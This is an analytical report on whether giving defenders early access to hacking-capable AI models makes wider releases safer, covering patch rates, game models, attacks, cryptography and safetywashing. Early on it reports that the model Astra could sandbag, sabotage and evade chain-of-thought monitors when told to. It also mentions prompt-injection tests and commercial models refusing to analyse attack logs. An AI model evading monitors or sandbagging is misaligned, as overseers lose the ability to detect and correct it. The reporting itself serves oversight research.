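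The system card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in material such as web pages, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran further tests of this kind with Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems. This resistance matters because a criminal who hijacked Astra could misuse its skills through an honest customer's account.

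The most worrying result concerned OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, which relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

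OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor overall. This is more reassuring about Astra's usual behaviour than about the monitors, which are meant to catch the model on the unusual occasions when its training fails. More help for defenders would not fix that weakness, although it might limit the damage if Astra or a criminal exploited it.

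OpenAI might also have argued that the delay showed it could be trusted. It did say that developing such models requires "a willingness to slow down" when protections are inadequate, and it had held back some larger training runs until late August. The delay is some evidence that the framework affected its behaviour. But OpenAI decided for itself when the protections were good enough, so outsiders would still need to examine the safeguards.

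### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to offer it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI described the model as better at finding and fixing flaws, and said it had trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited access because of the damage the model could do in the wrong hands. Together, these reasons amount to an argument that a restricted release would do more good than harm.

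Shao also reported that OpenAI saw security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI security to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, almost twice the 2025 total. A profitable product can still protect people, but OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to release GPT-6 Cyber even if it helped defenders only modestly.

GPT-6 Cyber came out two months after Astra, so it could not have given defenders a head start. GPT-5.6-Cyber came out 24 days before Astra, but it had not reached the Critical level, so defenders who used it would probably have missed some flaws that Astra could find. On the day GPT-6 Cyber launched, OpenAI said that it was letting more organisations and researchers test Astra for defensive work. Most of them were getting Astra's advanced security functions after the public had the general version, so this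 wider access protected people only if the general version's safeguards had held in the meantime.

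## Does giving defenders access first make a wider release safer?

Anthropic gave selected makers of critical software at least nine weeks with Mythos Preview before it sold a similar model to the public. That head start made the later release safer only if defenders found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, maintainers patched them, and users installed the patches before attackers got a comparable model.

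A weakness at any of these steps limits how much the head start helps. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers would later use, maintainers patch half of those in time, and half of all users install each patch in time. The head start then removes only 20% of the danger. Finding every flaw would raise that to 25%, while getting every user to install the patches would raise it to 40%.

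### A race between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the head start as a game. An AI company moves first by deciding how many weeks defenders will have a new model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and study it to see what it fixes. Each week that the attacker uses an exploit, the damage depends on how many machines still lack the patch.

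A better AI model raises the chance of completing each step in a given week. Nobody has measured these chances directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from published test results:

| Step | Weekly chance with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a patch into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
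| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance each week takes about three weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker therefore has a working exploit after about seven weeks, while the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, building the exploit takes almost twelve weeks, so the patch usually comes first.

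Giving both sides the better model doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. The attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half when both sides use Opus 4.6 to three weeks when both use Mythos Preview, because the newer model improved most at building exploits.

Landolt and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the full game. Moving both sides from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview raised their measure of attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. Keeping the attacker one generation behind lowered the frequency to 0.26 and cut the losses by more than a quarter.

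The company in the game also loses something for every week it delays a public release. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when there were two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there was one. The researchers reran the one-flaw game many times with different estimates of the models' abilities, and some head start was better than none in 95% of the runs.

Anthropic's nine weeks look short next to the game's 24, but the situations differ because a public release in the game gives attackers everything the model can do, whereas Fable 5 had safeguards. As long as those safeguards worked, defenders with Mythos Preview kept an advantage after Fable 5 went on sale. The 24 weeks also depend on how heavily the game penalizes delay, which the researchers had to choose because no public data exists.

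The game's most questionable assumption is that attackers can't get a better model until the company releases one. The game has no rival developer, and nobody steals the model. It also has only one defender, who gets access on the first day, so it can't show what happens to organisations that the company leaves out.

### When attackers can get a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) starts from the possibility that attackers will get a similar model elsewhere. A government or a large criminal group might steal one, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. A small hospital has fewer options. Withholding a model could therefore delay the hospital's access for longer than the attackers'.

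In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute for the model, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. If the company released nothing, 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would have a substitute after one year. The remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have the capability by then only if the company had released the model at the start.

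This doesn't show that the company should release the model. Amateur criminals may have no other way to get such a model, so they would gain the most from a release. Attackers might also get more out of the model than defenders do. And the conclusion reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. In one of Commey's examples of this case, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

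Commey also derives the chance that a head start succeeds, meaning that the selected defenders turn their access into protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's example value for μ, defenders need about five months on average. The formula then gives these chances of success:

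| Length of head start | If attackers need about a year | If attackers need about three months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 33% | 26% |
| 24 weeks | 58% | 37% |
| No limit | 72% | 38% |

A longer head start helps a great deal if attackers are slow to find a substitute. If they can find one in three months, extending the head start beyond 24 weeks achieves almost nothing, and the company would do better to help defenders work faster.

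These inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so Commey's results about which policy is best are illustrative too. Commey compared permanently restricted access, a head start followed by an open-weight release, and immediate open-weight releases with and without safeguards. In 2,048 combinations of assumptions, an immediate open release with safeguards did best in 44% and a head start in 31%. But permanent restriction did best in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on the range of assumptions. A company can't use these results to choose a policy, but it can use them to see what it would have to measure, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how quickly defenders turn access into protection. Commey writes that without such records, nobody can distinguish a head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

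### How long did the head start last?

Open-weight models best indicate when attackers could get a substitute for a restricted model, because nobody can vet their users. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months in 2025 and has narrowed since. Commey gives the institute's newer estimate as four to seven months.

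Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model in mid-August and held back its weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5. On a test of exploiting hardened software, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

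By this measure, the head start in finding flaws therefore lasted about 20 weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview. The head start in developing exploits lasted longer. A model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them can help defenders even when everyone has it. In March, InfoQ (2026) described this imbalance in Opus 4.6 as a temporary advantage for defenders, and a month later Mythos Preview had largely removed that advantage.

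These dates put an upper limit on the length of any head start, but attackers did not necessarily begin then. Some may have had stolen or resold access earlier, and others would have needed time to learn to use GLM-5.3.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers fixed 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox with Opus 4.6, and 271 in a later version with Mythos Preview. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were serious enough for an attacker to exploit when someone visited a malicious page. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in total in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

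The quality of the reports mattered as well as the quantity. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, only months earlier open-source projects mostly knew AI bug reports as unwanted "slop". Maintainers spend hours disproving such reports, which take almost no effort to produce.

Mozilla had the advantages of owning the code, employing people who understood it and being able to update users' software automatically. Other organisations that repaired their own software also moved quickly. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

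Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Security researchers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Fable 5 went on general sale 18 days later.

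Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day wait before publication, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who write patches were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. Outsiders can't tell from the total number of flaws whether the unpatched ones were obscure or dangerous.

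The first explanation, that the reports were recent, became less convincing as time passed. By May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had disclosed, or about 6%, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 flaws fixed and another 2,096 reported but not confirmed as fixed, so the confirmed share was still only about 9%.

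VulnCheck also calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of everything the models had found. That figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because the total includes thousands of minor flaws and others that nobody had checked. But it shows that the main shortage was of people to check reports and write patches, so paying maintainers would have helped more than giving Mythos Preview to more people who find bugs.

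It is hard to tell from these totals how much risk has fallen. Software can contain so many flaws that an attacker just uses one the defenders missed. In October, months after Mozilla's record April, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a freely available model, to build a web page that could copy files from the computers of at least some Firefox users who visited it.

### How fast do people install fixes?

Attackers can learn from patches. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits. They gave the models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. These exploits worked against the engine alone, so an attacker would have needed further steps to take over a computer.

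The model also built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code, for about $2,000 each. Every exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated one of the underlying flaws as unlikely to be exploited.

Users can't install updates that quickly. The Firefox fixes reached users a median of 19 days after appearing in public code, though Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses is relatively fast, but it typically takes seven days to get a patch onto 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Landolt and colleagues used an industry average of 63 days to repair a known flaw. Factories and hospitals often take longer, because they can't restart a machine whenever an update arrives.

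These figures don't measure how many people installed the patches that came out of Project Glasswing. Firefox users probably got most of them within weeks. A patch that a volunteer wrote in May could take much longer to reach users if thousands of companies had built the program into their own products. Those companies would be in more danger than before if they had not updated by the time attackers got a model that could read patches this well.

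### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks rose sharply a few months later. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of these breaches probably involved AI. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

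It is hard to blame any one release because several happened at about the same time. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ran out at the end of August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The British agency said that attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. A victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. The many newly disclosed flaws may also have contributed, since each patch gave attackers something to study.

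The attacks also don't show that the head start failed, because there might have been more without Mozilla's repairs and the others. The British agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. If so, most of the victims needed basic protections such as prompt updates and stronger logins. Project Glasswing concentrated on undiscovered flaws in important software, so it could have succeeded completely and still prevented few of these attacks.

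### The case for wide access

Two months before the rise began, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting AI's hacking abilities makes people less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from a new tool, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Attackers can also use open models, which trail closed ones by only a few months, and they have good reason to avoid a company that watches its customers. Saxe would therefore offer the strongest models widely and monitor for abuse.

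The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument, because safeguards meant to stop attackers delayed the victim's investigation. The company needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of what OpenAI's agents had done. Commey reports that leading commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

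But Hugging Face had engineers who could set up another model during an emergency. Wide access would help a small clinic without such staff much less. A criminal could use the same model against thousands of clinics and would need to succeed against only a few. Saxe's point that defenders outnumber attackers is less reassuring if most defenders have no security staff.

When companies restrict early access, they choose users who look after important software, so small organisations benefit only if they run that software and install the updates. A clinic that depends on an old program from a local supplier may get nothing from the head start and still face better-equipped attackers once access widens.

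AI companies have begun to offer help through security firms instead. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds its models into products and services that organisations already use. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. A clinic could pay a security firm to find and fix its flaws without applying for access to a model. If small organisations can afford the service, this suits them better than a release restricted to a few large companies or a general release.

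Saxe also wants American companies to publish more open-weight models, arguing that organisations in democracies will otherwise run Chinese models on their servers, and that this is more dangerous than giving attackers better tools. This argument is mainly about trust in suppliers. It could justify publishing a good general model, but not the model that is best at writing exploits.

The autumn attacks prompted Nathan Lambert, who researches and writes about open models, to reconsider a similar view. In early October, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open model in April. GLM-5.3 seemed comparably capable, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. Then a run of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", emerged in widely used software.

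*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, answers its title question with a partial yes. Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is "nervous" about it, and thinks "fine" was too mild a word for an expensive period of disruption. Lambert also gives more credit to people who predicted instability without predicting disaster, but still sees a large difference between technology companies working hard to keep their users safe and public infrastructure failing.

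Lambert's original test came too early to settle the question. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, find targets and carry out a campaign, so a quiet first month is weak evidence about the following year. For the same reason, the attacks in October don't show how much harm there will eventually be. The evidence so far fits Lambert's revised description of a faster and costlier version of existing crime better than it fits a collapse of the internet. It is also consistent with the months of repairs having prevented something worse.

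### Cryptography: when repairs take years

A head start of a few months is too short for some kinds of repair. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so people have to replace the method itself rather than correct the code.

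The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses. The government was already urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and which the companies say doesn't have the same weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the deadline for US government systems to switch from 2035 to 2030. Google aims to finish switching in 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with their most critical systems.

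Replacing cryptography is slow because organisations often don't know everywhere they use it. It is in websites, payment systems, software updates and equipment that nobody can update. Two systems that communicate must both support the new method before either can drop the old one. If two of the best-funded technology companies need months even in a hurry, a hospital or a water company may need years.

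Some of the harm would also be irreparable. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the National Security Agency, which protects US government communications, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2028 cannot protect records that someone copied in 2026.

Organisations may later have to replace the new methods too. Otto reports that Anthropic had separately weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It had not found a practical way to break them, but it had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security. The companies say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses described in their joint statement. Security officials therefore advise organisations to replace their cryptography in a way that makes it easy to replace again.

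For these reasons, giving defenders a few weeks with a model that could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography would do little to make its general release safe. The companies withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Those are good reasons to do the research and warn people, but they don't justify selling the ability to anyone who wants it before the replacement is finished.

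### Biology: when defences are physical

Biological defences take even longer than software ones to reach people after they are designed, because people have to test and manufacture them first. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. UK regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine that December. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

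A software company can copy a patch millions of times for almost nothing. A vaccine maker needs factories, trained staff and trial volunteers, and an AI model can speed up only some of that work. Protective equipment has the same limits, and many hospitals ran out of masks in early 2020 even though the designs already existed.

Biology also has no equivalent of scanning a program for flaws and fixing them. People can't make a vaccine against every virus that someone might design, and testing which altered viruses are dangerous can create a dangerous one, as in the 2011 bird flu experiments. Giving vaccine researchers a model with fewer biological safeguards for nine weeks might help them start useful projects, but they could not produce a tested vaccine in that time.

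The most reliable preparations don't depend on knowing the threat in advance. Good respirators, cleaner indoor air and early detection of unusual infections would help against many diseases, including natural ones. Governments could build these defences without anyone having access to a dangerous model, so a developer can't easily argue that they required releasing one.

### Building defences first

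Bostrom (2002) proposed this way of ordering technologies in *Existential Risks* and called it "differential technological development". It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people, especially from threats to human survival. He thought that people might have little power to stop a technology forever but could still influence which technologies arrived first.

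In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) turned this into advice for governments and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce another technology's risks. Safety technologies make the risky technology less dangerous, as safeguards do for an AI model. Defensive technologies limit the harm it causes, as vaccines do for a released virus. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger, as wind power can when it replaces coal. A funder would try to have these ready before the risky technology becomes widespread.

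This is a good argument for Project Glasswing, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to stop the other developers.

Giving defenders access first can reduce the harm a new model would do, because they can make repairs before the wider release, but the remaining harm may still be too great to justify that release. Similarly, a town that expects a chemical plant should build a fire station first. The fire station makes the plant less dangerous, and the town should consider that when deciding whether to allow the plant, but the town could still reasonably decide that the remaining danger is too great.

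A company can also use up the time that its defensive work gains. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to repair their systems and a dangerous model would become available in 18, leaving them six months to spare. A defensive tool that cuts the repairs to eight months gives them ten months to spare. But if the company takes this as a reason to release its own dangerous model in month nine, the hospitals have only one month to spare, instead of the six they would have had if the company had released neither the tool nor the model.

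The principle is harder to follow with software, because the same model is often both the protective technology and the dangerous one. A company may be able to control only who uses it first. Landolt and colleagues treat that control as the main way to protect people, but it works only while the company can keep the model from attackers and no rival releases an equivalent.

One practical objection is that people often guess wrongly about which technologies will be protective, and a developer has an obvious interest in describing its own products as protective. Another is that slowing a dangerous technology may be impossible when several countries are competing to build it. That is a reason to spend more on defence, since people can still speed up repairs. The repairs Mozilla made in April would have been worth making even if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.

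## How can a real justification be told from cover?

Suppose a journalist asks a company why it is releasing a model that can write exploits, and the company answers that its security scanner has helped hospitals fix thousands of flaws. That may be true, but it is a reason to keep running the scanner. The scanner's record is cover if people accept it in place of a reason for releasing the model.

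A justification is cover if its argument has a gap, whatever the company's motives. A company's founders might sincerely believe that people who protect hospitals can be trusted with a dangerous model, but they haven't justified releasing it if they don't explain why the public should have it. A company that built its scanner purely for publicity could still justify the release by showing that the scanner prevents far more harm than the model causes, that the scanner would shut down without the model's sales, and that nobody else could replace it. Motives still matter when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, because a company that wants publicity has more reason to exaggerate.

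One way to test whether a defensive product is cover is to remove it from the argument for releasing the model. If the company has also shown that the model does more good than harm, the argument still works. If little of the argument is left, the product is cover unless the company can explain how it affects the case for the model. If the product is a scanner, for example, the company could show that people have already repaired most of the flaws that the model's users could attack.

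A company that merely mentions its defensive work in an announcement is not necessarily using it as cover, since defenders need to know what they can apply for. A customer or a minister might also mistakenly treat the defensive work as a reason for the general release, even though the company never said it was.

### Were the restricted releases marketing?

Critics in 2026 more often accused the companies of marketing than of cover. In April, after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such releases as mostly hype. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic on a podcast of promoting the model through fear, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI, a rival, was reportedly planning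 a limited release of its own security system at the time.

Research by the security firm Aisle gave the charge some support, suggesting that free, openly available models could have detected several of the bugs Anthropic had publicised. But Aisle's researchers already knew where the bugs were and gave the models only those pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and confirming that they led to a real exploit. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had done both by itself.

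Other facts count in Anthropic's favour. It warned US officials about the model at least a month before the April report. Mozilla's engineers later used the model to fix 271 security bugs in Firefox, which would be hard to explain if the model's abilities were mostly hype.

A restricted release can be good marketing and still be the right decision. If Mythos Preview could help criminals hack into hospitals, Anthropic was right to limit access, even if the limits also made customers more eager to buy. The accusation that the restriction was marketing would matter more if Anthropic had relied on Mythos Preview's reputation instead of justifying the release of Fable 5, the general model that followed.

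### Does alarm about one model sell another?

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a broader version of this charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that warnings about AI can also work as advertising, whether or not the people giving them intend it. Companies that hope to sell shares at very high valuations need investors to believe their technology is very powerful, and a technology that might end civilisation sounds powerful. Customers may also conclude that it can handle everyday tasks such as email.

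By this reasoning, a warning about a restricted model can help sell a general one, because a company that calls one of its models too dangerous for the public also tells people that it is good at building models. The effect should be strongest when the two products are the same system with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are. In July, Anthropic ran a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it as a hint that the technology could be lethal.

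Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, denied that the warnings were a stunt and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and largely agrees that the warnings are sincere, but argues that a sincere warning can still help sales.

AI leaders' warnings can also hurt their companies. Some people have blamed the warnings for the public's dislike of AI. In a reply that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the dislike was a big problem but thought its main cause was a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He also rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" to win people over. Warnings might impress investors and business customers while putting off everyone else. Neither Serazio nor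 Amodei measures the overall effect on sales.

When judging a release, it is important to know whether the company's warning about the model was accurate and what the company did about it. A company that restricts a model after warning about it has acted consistently, but if it sells a version to everyone, it has to show what changed between the warning and the sale.

### A pause, then a model that refuses less

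On a Friday in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The following Monday, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer risky requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* put the two events side by side in its headline, which made OpenAI look inconsistent.

The article then largely defends the company. OpenAI had paused work on Astra because the model might be Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, but it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, the lower level. Companies and researchers who defend computer systems had also been asking for fewer refusals. In June, about 100 security researchers had signed an open letter against the US restrictions on Fable 5, arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, an early customer for GPT-5.6-Cyber,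 said the model had finished in under a day work that older models had left unresolved for weeks.

The sequence also does not fit the definition of cover, because OpenAI did not offer the pause as a reason to release GPT-5.6-Cyber. It gave separate reasons for that release. But someone could still have wrongly concluded that a company careful enough to pause Astra must have been right to release GPT-5.6-Cyber.

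The Next Web makes a better criticism when it calls OpenAI's argument "unfalsifiable". OpenAI said that defenders needed the model before attackers began using AI on a large scale, and nobody can prove that OpenAI chose the right moment. But parts of the argument can be tested. For each flaw that defenders report, investigators could later check whether attackers exploited it and, if so, whether a patch was already available. If attackers rarely targeted the kinds of flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber finds, the defenders' head start would have been worth little.

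Astra itself went on general release less than a month after the pause. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, complained in the same headline that OpenAI "releases it anyway". OpenAI could reply that it had spent those weeks strengthening its safeguards and that it published evidence of the danger. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built a web page that could break out of a browser and run commands on the computer.

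These disclosures helped outsiders understand the risk, but they also advertised what Astra could do. Disclosures that make a product look worse are better evidence of good faith. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, and that GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote worse vulnerability reports than the general model. Anthropic published figures showing how few of the serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects had been fixed. Neither company had much to gain commercially from publishing these results, so they are a reason to believe the companies' other figures, but they don't make up for a missing justification.

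### Safetywashing

A company uses a product as cover when it invokes that product to excuse another. In a related problem, called safetywashing, a company presents an ordinary improvement in a single product's ability as an improvement in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. These covered general abilities, such as mathematics and answering medical questions. The researchers put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each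 safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score lower on the safety benchmark.

| What a high score is meant to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday ethical rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
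| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −86.0% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They thought companies had a particular incentive to use such scores when under pressure from the public or regulators.

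An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer in that respect, even if it improved only because it was larger. But the developer can't cite the result as evidence of special work on safety, and the larger model probably also knows more about cyberattacks. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measures nothing useful could also be unrelated to capability.

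Later researchers found further problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time:

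F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models tested did worse than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model could score well for safety on one benchmark and poorly on another. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so Llama's good result may be partly due to its inability to complete the tasks.

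Real safety progress is still possible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from general improvements alone.

The same distinction helps in judging defensive releases. The general progress that made Mythos Preview better at finding flaws also made it better at writing exploits. A rising number of flaws found is therefore a measure of capability, and a company would be safetywashing if it presented that number alone as progress on safety. Astra's higher refusal rate in jailbreak tests is better evidence of safety work, because Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve with general ability.

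Even a good test of a model can't show who will use it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry skill, which helps students and can also help someone trying to do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what people can do with a model's help when they attempt a malicious task. For a defensive release, a company could run the same kind of trial with security teams and with people playing attackers, and compare how much the model helped each group.

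### Does doing good make companies careless?

If moral licensing applied to AI companies, doing good with a defensive product might make a developer less careful about its next release.

The idea comes from a 2001 study by the psychologists Monin and Miller. In one experiment, participants chose one of five applicants for a job. The best-qualified applicant was a woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Participants then read about a second job and said whether it would suit one sex, or one race, better. Those who had first seen an outstanding woman or Black man were more willing to prefer a man or a white person for the second job. Monin and Miller thought the first choice had given participants evidence that they weren't prejudiced.

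Hundreds of papers followed. A 2015 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggested that researchers had been less likely to publish failures. Others later corrected for this and got an estimate of 0.18 with one method and −0.05, practically zero, with another.

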